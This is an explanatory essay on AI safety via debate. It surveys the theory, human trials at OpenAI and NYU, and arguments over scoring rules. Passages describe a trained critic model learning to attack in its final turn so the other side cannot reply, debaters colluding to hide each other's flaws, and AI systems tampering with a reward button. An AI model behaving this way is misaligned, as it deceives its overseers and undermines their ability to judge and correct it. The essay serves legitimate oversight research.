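Kovařík replied that he had been imagining someone who has a weak opinion they wouldn't act on, runs a debate, becomes fully convinced and then acts. He thought either standard could be right, depending on how debate is used. That seems fair, since an improvement on average is good enough if people treat the result as one more piece of evidence, but not if they use debate to approve decisions in which a single confident mistake could do great harm.

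Shah's other, more fundamental objection concerned how the judge learns. In the debates that the 2018 paper describes, Alice can make a large claim and Bob can attack any part of it. The PSPACE theorem relies on this to extend what a limited judge can decide. Feature debate leaves it out, and the judge learns only from the facts on display. Shah argued informally that this reduced what debate could do from PSPACE to P, the problems a fast judge can solve alone.

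He then showed how debaters who can challenge each other would deal with the hard questions. In the five-fact example, Alice asks Bob which fact is false. He has to name one, the judge checks it, and Bob loses. If someone objects that this question is harder than the original one and so shouldn't be allowed, Alice can instead use the halving method from the prime-counting debate until Bob has committed to a single fact. Five facts take at most three challenges, and a million take about 20.

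The odd-or-even question works the same way. If Alice says the total is odd and Bob says it is even, they must also disagree about at least one half of the list, so repeatedly halving it leads them to a single fact that the judge can check. Distracting evidence is also much less effective, because Alice can make Bob say which of his objections has no answer and then address only that one. If the answer has many parts, Bob has to say which part fails.

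Shah accepted that some questions don't split up neatly. The judge might then start and end at 1/2, which he thought was fine because the debate would have neither helped nor misled anyone. In ordinary language, he hoped the debaters would say that the debate was too short to provide evidence either way. A judge who keeps changing sides is being surprised repeatedly, which is reasonable in a very surprising world, but such worlds are rare by definition.

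### What Kovařík conceded and what he didn't

Kovařík agreed that the specific examples disappear once debaters can challenge each other's claims. The 2019 paper had already listed such claims among the most promising additions to the model. In its example, a debater who says that a brown patch is a dog's ear is committed to everything that follows, including the colour of each pixel. But the paper proposed representing the connections between claims as a network of probabilities, and Shah thought the judge in that version would still learn only from the evidence shown to it.

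Kovařík said he had meant the examples to illustrate problems he expected in all kinds of debate. He argued that, whatever the rules, a debater can move a given judge only so far from what the judge already believes, and a true claim beyond that limit will lose. He couldn't say what such a claim would look like without knowing the rules. It then matters whether a debater can convince the judge that a question is too hard to explain, without making that a winning reply to every question.

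He also pointed out that a judge with mistaken beliefs can be constantly surprised by an ordinary world. The paper suggests modelling such a judge by replacing the correct probabilities π with wrong ones. If the judge in the five-fact example thinks each fact has a 10% chance of being true, instead of the correct 50%, three true facts raise the judge's belief only to 1%, and Alice's score falls from −0.5 to −0.98. Shah replied that every method of alignment has to assume that people are right about some things. That's true, but the methods differ in how much they need people to be right about, and Kovařík and Carey suggested studying how quickly debate gets worse as the judge departs from the ideal. The UK AI Security Institute later proposed letting an opponent overrule a small share of the judge's answers, which is one attempt to deal with this problem.

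Shah was right about the examples, and he and Kovařík ended up broadly in agreement. But the limits did return in another form, as Kovařík had said they would. Shah's method halves a list of facts each round, so N rounds can search only about 2ᴺ facts. He suggested that developers could go further by running debates repeatedly, each building on systems trained in the last.

Feature debate is also less artificial than it may seem. Khan and colleagues ran something close to one when they showed model judges only verified quotations, and the judges were more accurate than when they also saw the debaters' arguments. Most of those questions probably depended on a few passages, and under Kovařík and Carey's first theorem, debate succeeds in such cases.

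### When Bob has to guess where the mistake is

Shah's solution relies on the assumption, also made in the 2019 model, that the debaters know everything about the world. Suppose one of a million facts is false and Bob is the honest debater. If he knows which one, he can lead the judge to it in only 20 steps. If he has to guess which half contains it at every step, his chance of ending up at the right fact is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, the same as if he picked a fact at random.

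The rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* let debaters split claims and challenge the parts, as Shah wanted, without assuming that Bob knows where the mistake is. The paper uses a number called fractional block sensitivity, ρ, to measure how hard it is for Bob to find one. Bob picks a part of the claim to challenge at random, and he can choose how likely he is to pick each part. With the best choice of probabilities, his chance of hitting a mistake is guaranteed to be at least 1/ρ, whichever combination of mistakes would overturn Alice's conclusion.

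For a claim that five things are all true, the sensitivity ρ is 5, because any one of them could be the only false one. It is also 5 for a claim about whether the number of true facts is odd, since changing any one of them changes the answer. No question about five yes/no facts can have a higher sensitivity, so two of Kovařík and Carey's 2019 examples are as hard as possible by the later measure, too. Repeatedly splitting the claim in half doesn't reduce the sensitivity, because the sensitivities of successive levels multiply. A million facts need about 20 levels with a sensitivity of 2 each, so the total is still about a million.

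Alice therefore loses under these rules if she claims that a million separate facts are all true, even when they are. Kovařík expected some true claims to be unwinnable under any rules, and this is a clear example. But he was thinking of limits on how far a debater can lead the judge, whereas here the difficulty is that Bob can't find the mistake.

For claims that are less sensitive, the later results are stronger than anything in the 2019 paper. If Alice's claim is correct, she can win by being honest whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can almost always win by being honest whatever Alice does. This holds for each question separately, much like Kovařík and Carey's strict standard, which requires the right answer in every world. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses a standard closer to their lenient one, under which a debate succeeds if every equilibrium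 leads to correct answers on almost all the questions that come up.

### A judge who knows that the evidence is selected

The judge in feature debate also ignores the fact that the debaters choose what to show, a weakness unrelated to the debate's length. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a judge who takes this into account. As in feature debate, the debaters can present only evidence that the judge can verify. But this judge announces in advance the rule for deciding the winner from the evidence, and can choose a rule that works well when debaters select their evidence.

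In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each may submit four historical cases. The politician believes that 32 cases support one side and 8 support the other, but doesn't know which side has the 32. Both economists can find four good cases, so a judge who weighed only those eight would see a tie.

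However, the economist with 32 cases has far more to choose from. The politician can take advantage of this with a rule that has nothing to do with wages, such as preferring countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit.

A more systematic version of this rule ranks every possible set of four cases at random and publishes the ranking. Whoever submits the higher-ranked set wins. The side with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets of four and the side with 8 can form only 70, so the weaker side's chance of having the highest-ranked set is 70 in 36,030, or about 0.2%. If each economist could submit only one case, that chance would be 8 in 40, or 20%.

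The error of this rule is generally inversely proportional to the stronger side's advantage in available moves, and Heckett and Conitzer show that no rule can do better in every case when the debaters don't know what evidence the other has. When they do know, the judge can do much better. The judge randomly marks some moves as preferred, few enough that the weaker side has only a handful, and randomly decides beforehand which preferred move beats which. The stronger side knows which moves its opponent could play, and will almost certainly have a preferred move that beats all of them. The error then shrinks faster than any fixed power of the advantage.

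This solves part of the problem in the used-car example, where the side with more evidence couldn't show it in two rounds. But the rule rewards the side with more evidence to choose from, regardless of its quality. In the car example, it would favour five weak facts over two strong ones even if the strong ones should decide the matter. The judge also needs to know roughly what evidence could exist in each situation and how likely each situation is. The economists' ranking alone would cover about 65 million sets. Even with all that information, deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

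## OpenAI's 2019 debates between people on physics questions

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving had people play all three roles in the debate game at OpenAI. They found that human debaters dodge questions and change what they meant by a word, which debaters in the mathematical models never do. They reasoned that if no set of rules could get honest answers from human experts, rules probably wouldn't get them from an AI system with more knowledge than any expert. Barnes and colleagues described the work in February 2020, and Barnes and Christiano added more fixes to the rules that December.

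Two people who understood a physics problem debated it before a judge who didn't. One, the honest debater, defended the right answer and said only true things, while the other defended a clearly worse answer however they could. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

Most of the problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, the air weighs almost nothing, and the ice melts into that same weight of water.

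The team also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but preferred physics because the judge had to deal with unfamiliar concepts as well as missing facts. Good questions were hard to find. The team dropped one about the odd behaviour of slinkies because videos showed what happened but nobody could explain why. For several others, the team found a reasonable argument for a different answer while building a dishonest case.

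### Free-form debates failed

At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their verdicts with the answers people gave before any debate and after reading a single explanation. The workers rushed, so the team switched to able, motivated judges who could also question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one.

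After that, the team gave up on statistical comparisons. They ran debates mostly among themselves, looked for a way the dishonest side could win, changed the rules to stop it and tried again. Barnes later told Filan, the host of AXRP, that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this.

The most basic problem was that debaters could evade questions. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "density varying" meant and adding a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and each side ended up repeating the most persuasive part of its case.

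A cleverer judge might not have helped much. Barnes told Filan that someone listening to two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters know which one to pursue, so the rules should use their knowledge.

The repair was recursive debate, which repeatedly narrows to one disputed point. In the February 2020 rules, a round went like this:

1. Both debaters support their side at the same time, with two to four short claims. The whole argument has to fit in 250 characters.
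2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument.
3. The debater facing an objection either concedes it or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When nobody challenges an objection, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. They also told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a judge could accept anything both sides agreed on and vote against anyone caught lying. This assumption won't always hold in AI training, but if honesty beats every dishonest strategy before a judge who makes it, being honest is still the best strategy.

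### True claims that add up to a false picture

A dishonest debater could also win with true claims by breaking the problem down in a misleading way. For example, they might correctly say that ice is lighter than water, that a bubble makes the ice float higher, and that more of the ice therefore sits above the surface. They might then conclude that this extra ice will raise the water level when it melts, when in fact the melted ice only fills the space that the floating ice had pushed aside.

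In free-form debates, an honest debater who spent the time attacking an opponent's misleading case seemed to do worse than one who had presented a case first. It helped to have both sides present their cases and attack each other's at the same time. But recursion made the problem worse in another way, because the honest debater had to pick one of the opponent's claims to dispute and all of them were true.

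Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can pursue that question and explain why the true claims don't support the conclusion. For a similar reason, Barnes and Christiano stopped asking judges whether claims were true. A judge would struggle to say whether "The King of France is bald" is true or false, since France has no king, but can still say which of two answers is more helpful.

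### What does "the iceberg" mean?

Ambiguous words become more dangerous when a debate narrows to a small point, because that point is taken out of its context. In another iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from the bubble, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. Whether the argument works depends on what "the iceberg" includes.

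| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would the increase make water spill? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | Yes | No |
| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |

If the claim refers only to the ice, it is true but irrelevant, because the extra room the ice takes up was previously filled by air. If it refers to the ice and the air together, it is relevant but false. The dishonest debater says they meant only the ice when the honest debater disputes the increase, and both the ice and the air when the honest debater disputes the spill. A judge who sees only the disputed half of the argument finds it reasonable.

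The honest debater could ask for a definition, but a hard debate may contain dozens of vague words and not enough room to define them all. The judge can't punish vagueness either, because honest debaters are also vague when they have only 250 characters.

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate began, but nobody could do that, since an opponent can always ask about something else. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater that didn't know what the debater learned later. This became cross-examination, in which a copy of each debater is saved whenever they make a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument the opponent plans to attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning is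 convenient.

For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater says nine. The honest debater narrows the dispute to the numbers up to 10, where there are four primes but the dishonest debater claims five. To defend that count, the dishonest debater says there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

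The trick is to count 5 twice. The primes up to 5 are 2, 3 and 5, so the first figure, three, is right. The second figure, two, is also right if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, because the primes are then 5 and 7. The honest debater therefore asks the saved copy to define "between" using the signs <, > and =. In the example from Barnes and colleagues, the copy answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest debater attacks the false claim that there are two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead, because both ranges would contain 5.

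The copy could also answer at random, but the rules let a debater ask it the same question about ten times and choose which answers to show. If the copy picks between two meanings with equal probability, asking ten times will produce both meanings in 99.8% of cases, and the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The same rule can put an honest debater who sometimes misspeaks at a disadvantage. If an honest copy gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, asking ten times will produce at least one wrong answer in 40% of cases, and the judge would have to decide whether it was a mistake or an evasion.

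A debater can still refuse to commit to any meaning. The team hoped the honest debater could then quote the refusal to show that the opponent was being unhelpful, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

### Cross-examining people

The team could not save copies of its human debaters, so it needed substitutes for saved copies. One substitute let a debater who got a surprising answer return to the original statement and replay the debate from there, with the statement's meaning now fixed. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever.

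The other substitute used teams of two. If Alice suspected that Bob had changed his meaning, Bob's partner, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, would answer the same question as Bob. Alice's partner would then guess which answer came from Bob's partner, and a correct guess would win the debate. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should make an accusation at once. Another commenter agreed and called this a fatal flaw. By December, Barnes and Christiano had described a simpler version without the guessing, in which a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered the questions. This gave debaters a reason to leave their teammates clear notes about what they meant.

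Cross-examination is much easier with language models than with people. A model knows only what the text it receives says about the debate, so developers can remove the later turns and question a copy of the model as it was earlier. But the honest debater also needs to predict the copy's answers, or at least have time to question it before choosing what to attack. The team hoped to ensure this by making both debaters copies of one model that share their internal activity.

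### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle a class of questions that is probably much larger. The 2018 theorem covered PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues reported a proof that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check, though those proofs may be exponentially long.

Suppose a university has 2¹⁰⁰ exams, and you can use a short formula to work out which pairs share a student and so can't take place at the same time. You want to know whether all the exams can fit into three time slots. If they can, a timetable would prove it, but it would be too long for anyone to write down.

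Alice says the exams can be scheduled without a clash. Bob knows they can't, so any timetable she has in mind must contain one. He names two exams that share a student, and the judge asks Alice for their slots. In an ordinary debate, she could answer without having a timetable, by putting the first exam in slot 1 and then, knowing that Bob is looking for a clash, the second in slot 2. With cross-examination, the judge asks one saved copy of Alice about the first exam and another about the second, and neither copy knows which other exam matters. The copies can answer consistently only by following a timetable fixed in advance, and Bob has picked two exams that this timetable puts in the same slot. If the copies answer at random instead, the judge can expose them by asking several copies about the same exam.

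Alice has in effect committed to the whole timetable, although the judge has seen only two entries. Police use the same idea when they question two suspects in separate rooms. Complexity theorists had shown decades earlier that a fast judge who can question several advisers separately can check anything in NEXP.

Vague words pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The full meaning of everything a debater says is too long to write out, and an ordinary debate lets them fill it in as they go. Cross-examination fixes the meaning at the start. But Bob can find the clash among 2¹⁰⁰ exams only because the proof assumes he has unlimited computing power. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023, this leaves open whether real models could play the game, and whether limits on computing power would favour the dishonest side. The February 2020 report had already given an example of a long argument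 whose flaw the honest debater couldn't find, and it also suggested that cross-examination might leave the game without an equilibrium.

In their 2026 work on how little a judge needs to read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for something weaker. Alice writes out every step before Bob points to a mistake, so the complete record commits her and no saved copy is needed. This only works when the argument is short enough to write down.

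### Paying to continue

The February rules let the dishonest debater choose what to pursue next. When the team tried picking at random which debater would choose, a dishonest debater could raise the same question whenever they were picked, and the debate might never reach a point the judge could decide. A debater who can always force a draw does almost as much damage as one who can win, because a method that mostly produces draws is useless for training.

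Barnes and Christiano therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to lose the points. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses, and if both are, one is picked at random to choose. An honest debater who knows where the lie is can choose several times, expose it and recover the points by winning, while a dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake keeps losing points without finding one.

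Suppose a win is worth 1 point and the fee is 0.02 points per choice. An honest debater who wins after ten choices nets 0.8 points, while one who repeats a question 50 times gains nothing even by winning. But an honest debater who needs more than 50 choices would lose points overall even with a win. The fee has to be small enough for the longest honest debate, which lets a dishonest debater stall for about that long.

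Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination seemed to help in practice and gave worked examples in which it did. They published no accuracy figures for their final rules, so it is unknown whether judges reached 90%. The rule changes are good responses to the tricks they target, but the evidence for them is their designers' judgment.

### Short arguments about stories

Researchers at New York University later ran larger trials that did measure accuracy, using the QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories that Khan and colleagues also used. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), fourteen experienced writers read the stories and argued for a right or wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, five times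 higher for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend.

The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question to look at the story and answer. Each judge alternated between three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with the quotations and the arguments. On about half the questions, the wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On those, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with arguments as well, so adding the arguments didn't help. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had stopped trusting the arguments and ignored them.

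The two arguments in this trial didn't respond to each other, so it was barely a debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a written reply to each argument, gave judges five minutes and kept only the better-performing half of the judges from a pilot. Judges could also decline to answer. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments and 72.2% with the replies as well. The differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign that debate helped. When the scoring rewarded caution more strongly, judges declined more often and the arguments still made no significant difference.

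### Longer debates with hidden stories

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result from the same collection of questions the following year, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Most of their 19 participants were undergraduates on the university's debate team, and they took turns as debaters and judges. Judges could see none of the story except quotations that the software marked as genuine. They could question the debaters after every round and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. In consultancy, the adviser could write twice as much per round. The team also tried GPT-4 as debater and adviser.

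| Who argued | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| One person | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
| GPT-4 against itself | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| GPT-4 alone | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

When people did the arguing, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04), and debate took about two thirds as much text. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate made no detectable difference. GPT-4 debated poorly and kept repeating quotations. It was also poor at defending wrong answers. When it argued for one alone, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a person did.

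Michael and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier trials to the judges' questions, the hidden stories and the open-ended length, which meant a debater could always answer a lie. Hiding the story also changes what the comparison means, because judges who can skim it already score about 70%, while those who can't see it start at 50%, so almost any genuine quotation will help them.

Quotations can't fully explain the result, though. Advisers working alone quoted more of the story than debaters did (5.8% versus 3.5%), yet their judges did worse. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancy, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest adviser, whereas an opponent would have supplied it.

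Judges in the debates between people reached about two dozen wrong verdicts. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. Both problems are fixable, but the judges' overconfidence is more worrying. Judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. The scoring penalized this heavily, since a judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer loses 6.6 points, while one who says "50%" at the start loses 1. Judges of debates between people lost 0.89 points on average, only slightly less than if they had said "50%" without listening. In the other three conditions, judges did worse than that.

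These free-form debates worked much better than the ones at OpenAI, though 84% is still short of the 90% target. Because some questions were flawed, the team estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%. The free-form debates probably worked better because of the kind of question they used. A genuine quotation can settle what happened in a story, but nothing similar settles what "the iceberg" means. Michael and colleagues also didn't find long, confusing arguments to be a serious problem, but they caution that the problem might return with harder questions.

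### Trials since 2025

Consultancy may also be too easy to beat. Its adviser is wrong half the time, which makes it useless to anyone who simply believes it, whereas real AI systems are right more often than not. In the 2023 trial, judges were right about 60% of the time with a dishonest human adviser and about 88% with an honest one, for an average of 74%. If the adviser had been honest nine times out of ten, the same judges would have averaged 85%, as good as debate. Judges who always agreed with that adviser would have scored 90%, but they would have missed every lie, and the purpose of oversight is to catch lies.

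*Confirmation bias* tested this more realistic case. Its 192 participants answered hard questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were false.

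The trials with stronger debaters are more encouraging. In the COVID-19 study and in the 2026 trial by Carro and colleagues, debate improved people's accuracy and a single adviser didn't. In the 2026 trial, the debate group started about ten points lower than the adviser group, so some of its gain may be chance, but it finished about nine points higher, close to the gap in the 2023 trial. Carro and colleagues then asked other participants about a related point that the debate hadn't covered. These participants' accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, too small a change to rule out chance.

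Carro and colleagues also told their debaters to keep to one coherent line of reasoning, because they expected the models to exploit ambiguous wording and drift towards the same position. Claude Opus 4.5 could follow that instruction, but a model trained only to win would have no reason to. Cross-examination is meant to force such a model to be consistent, but none of these later trials with human judges used it.

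## Scoring rules under which dishonest answers can win

Exposing a lie only helps if the judge gives the win to the right side. The 2018 paper's sample instruction, to reward whoever said the most useful true thing, doesn't cover what the judge should do when both debaters have said something false, or when a claim is too big to check. In July 2020 Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked on LessWrong what the instructions should be. He wanted a rule that makes honesty the best strategy for fully trained debaters, helps debaters who are still learning, and is simple enough for a person to follow.

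In his test case, the judge wants to know the sum of a long list of numbers but can add only two at a time. The debaters are supposed to narrow their disagreement by halving the list, as in the prime-counting debate.

### Three ways to pick a winner

Under the obvious rule, the judge sides with whichever answer seems more likely to be true after the debate. Demski thought this would teach untrained debaters very little. The judge has no reason to believe their figures for the two halves of the list, so splitting the list doesn't persuade the judge. Catching Alice in a lie doesn't help Bob much either, because his answer may also be wrong. The rule also causes trouble late in training. If Alice answers first and usually picks the best answer, the judge learns to believe her and to dismiss Bob's objections as probable lies, so she no longer needs to justify her claims.

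School debating uses a different rule, under which a statement counts as true until someone refutes it, and a refutation stands until someone refutes it in turn. Demski quickly rejected this rule because it rewards whoever speaks last.

He had more hope for a rule under which the first debater to say something false loses. A statement counts as false if the judge can see that it is, perhaps with the opponent's help. But this rule punishes debaters for making claims that others can check, because those claims give the opponent more to attack. Suppose Alice says the sum is 92 and gives no breakdown. Bob says it is 91, with 50 in the first half of the list and 41 in the second. Alice calls him a liar and won't say which half is wrong. The judge can't add up the list, so neither debater has said anything the judge can see is false. The judge then has to decide whom to trust, which favours Alice.

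Christiano replied that the judge's conclusions should depend on how many rounds are left. With none left, the judge makes a best guess and accepts only what is obvious. With more left, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended any statement the opponent didn't challenge. Challenged statements go to a further round, as in OpenAI's recursive debates. So Alice can no longer just refuse to engage. If she challenges neither of Bob's figures, the judge accepts them, and Bob wins because he justified his answer and she didn't. If she challenges the 50, they debate the first half of the list.

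This works for the list if both debaters are already good at finding errors. Christiano acknowledged that the judge's assumption would be false early in training. He also said that "basically the open research question" is what a judge can infer when two conflicting answers both seem defensible in a debate of a given length.

### Why a losing debater keeps arguing

Under any rule that awards a single win at the end, a debater who has lied may gain nothing by admitting it. Suppose Alice has exposed Bob's lie. Bob is certain to lose if he concedes, but he might have a 10% chance of winning if he makes up a reply. Being caught in a second lie would leave him no worse off than conceding.

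Barnes and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with their own rules, which let debaters concede individual objections. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that has a better chance, whether or not it's true. The opponent should contest it only if contesting offers a better chance than conceding. A concession may therefore be tactical rather than an admission that the objection was right. The debaters' tactics in turn depend on how the judge will interpret concessions, and the team hadn't worked out what the judge should conclude from them.

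A team at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, saw a trained model exploit this kind of incentive in 2026. One copy of the model solved mathematics problems, and another won only by convincing a judge that the solution was wrong, so it could never gain by admitting a solution was right. In the longer version of the game, the critic learned to agree at first and then attack the solution in its last turn, when the other copy could no longer respond. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. But the solutions kept getting more accurate, so a scoring rule can make the critic dishonest while still improving the answers people would use.

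### Assigned sides and free answers

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought the judge should simply give an honest opinion, and that developers could help beginners by first training them on debates between people. She was picturing a different game, in which one debater argues for "yes" and the other for "no". Demski agreed that assigned sides removed much of his objection to honest judging, since the judge no longer has a reason to trust Alice more than Bob. But one debater must then defend the wrong answer, so they can't both be honest at equilibrium. The remaining hope is that the judge can usually tell which one is wrong.

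Letting debaters choose their own answers, as in the 2018 proposal, causes other problems. If Bob sees Alice's answer and must give a different one, the judge knows that a skilled Alice has probably taken the best answer. If they answer simultaneously, they may well give the same answer because they are copies of one model, leaving the judge nothing to compare.

Shah suggested sampling again whenever the answers match, or giving debaters a bonus for variety and phasing it out during training. Demski pointed out that two copies can agree on a wrong answer, so skipping to another question would leave the model untrained on the questions it consistently gets wrong. Sampling again on the same question avoids that, but it could take very many attempts. He also considered hiding from the judge who had answered first, although the debaters might then argue about that. The MATS team ran into the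 matching problem in practice. When both copies proposed a solution, they often gave essentially the same one, then either agreed or argued over details that didn't matter.

### Rewarding both debaters, or neither

If zero-sum scoring encourages a losing debater to bluff, one possible fix is to make the debaters less opposed. Irving and colleagues had worried that this could lead to collusion, and in July 2020 Kovařík explained how it could keep debaters quiet about each other's flaws.

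Suppose Alice's and Bob's answers each have a hidden flaw, and each debater knows about the flaw in the other's answer. The table uses invented scores to compare zero-sum scoring with a rule that rewards both debaters if both answers look good.

| What the debaters do | Zero-sum scoring | Reward for two good-looking answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice +1, Bob +1 |
| Only Bob speaks up | Alice −1, Bob +1 | Alice −1, Bob +1 |
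| Both speak up | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

Under zero-sum scoring, Bob does better by pointing out the flaw in Alice's answer, whatever Alice does. Under the other rule, he gets his point by staying silent. Speaking up can't earn him more, and it loses him the point if Alice retaliates. If both stay silent, the judge gets two flawed answers and no warning about either.

Punishing both debaters when a debate is inconclusive has a similar effect. In Kovařík's example, Bob notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise his chance of winning by 5 percentage points but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose he starts with an even chance of winning, which rises to 55% if he speaks up and the judge isn't confused. He then wins 49.5% of the time, loses 40.5% and confuses the judge 10%. If a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a confused judge 0, speaking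 up is worth 0.09 points on average and silence is worth 0. If confusion counts as a loss for both debaters, speaking up is worth −0.01, so Bob does better by keeping quiet.

A commenter objected that a zero-sum score doesn't guarantee that the debaters want opposite things. Training might leave one system wanting a human finger near the reward button and the other wanting no current to flow through it. These goals conflict while the button works normally, but the systems could achieve both by unplugging it and pushing it against someone. Even debaters with exactly opposite goals can cooperate if they disagree about the facts. Kovařík gave the example of a sweet that one person thinks is chocolate and an enemy thinks is poison. Both are happy for the first person to eat it. He replied that copies of the same model would rarely disagree this way, and that stopping a system from tampering with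 its reward is a problem for any advanced AI.

### Demski's case for unequal payoffs

Demski reached the opposite conclusion about scoring that December, in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He asked what debate could guarantee if hard questions don't always break into pieces that a person can judge. He assumed instead that whenever an answer is bad, someone could explain why to the judge. He called such an explanation a defeater, and assumed that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own. The idea came from Stuart Armstrong, who had conjectured that if a future were terrible, someone could explain to us why.

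This would protect the judge from misleading arguments, but it wouldn't let the judge settle much harder questions. In the terms of the 2018 theorem, Demski expected something closer to NP, where the judge can check an answer when given the right evidence, than to PSPACE. He imagined a judge choosing a delivery route who approves any route described as "peaceful" without checking its length. A single adviser would learn to use that word. In a debate, an opponent could use an extra round to point out the trick, and the judge would correct the mistake by checking the distance. For harder questions, Demski suggested letting the judge run smaller debates along the way.

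His version of the game gives points after every turn:

1. Alice proposes an answer.
2. Bob either concedes or attacks it. The judge considers the attack on its merits, assuming that nobody will refute it.
3. If the attack seems decisive, Bob gains 1 point and Alice loses 2. Otherwise Bob gets nothing.
4. Alice can now attack Bob's argument on the same terms. The debate continues until someone concedes or it stops at random.

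In his example, someone asks what to do with $100 they have found. Alice suggests buying a kitten. Bob objects that the person might have to move to a home that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work. Alice replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. Bob concedes. If the judge finds both attacks convincing, each debater finishes with −1.

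The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate might stop just after a lie. Suppose it stops after each turn with probability p, and the opponent always exposes the lie if it continues. If the penalty were 1 point, a lie would be worth p points on average, which is more than the 0 points for conceding. With a penalty of 2, it's worth

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

At p = 10%, that is −0.8 points, so the debater should concede. Because points accumulate, the same holds for a debater who has already lied five times.

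Demski saw another advantage in his game. Nobody in it has to lie, so if researchers could detect lying by looking inside a model, they could punish it directly. In a zero-sum game where the second debater must give a different answer, the same punishment might stop the training from working, because it would fall on a debater who has no honest answer left.

### Does a liar get away with it?

Under these payoffs, each successful attack lowers the debaters' combined score by a point, so both players in the kitten debate would have done better if Bob had conceded immediately. Demski acknowledged that Kovařík's criticism applied whenever the debaters weren't already honest. If convincing false replies are always available, his game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain a little by making the other lose more. Honest debaters would also concede so early that they'd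 get little practice at exposing lies.

Shah made the problem more specific in the comments. Suppose Alice opens with a lie that Bob can expose. He would gain 1 point for exposing it, but would then lose 2 if Alice found a convincing false reply. If the probability of such a reply is q, his expected gain is 1 − 2q points, so he should concede and let the lie stand when q is above 50%. Demski agreed that this was "really bad".

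Shah also argued that zero-sum scoring works under much the same assumptions. If false replies to true arguments run out before the debate ends, the honest debater always has the last word. If they never run out, no scoring rule can guarantee honesty, because the judge can't tell true arguments from false ones when both have convincing replies. Demski largely accepted this and added a note to the essay conceding that it gave little reason to prefer payoffs that aren't zero-sum. He still hoped that true refutations would be easier to find than false ones, in which case training might favour honesty.

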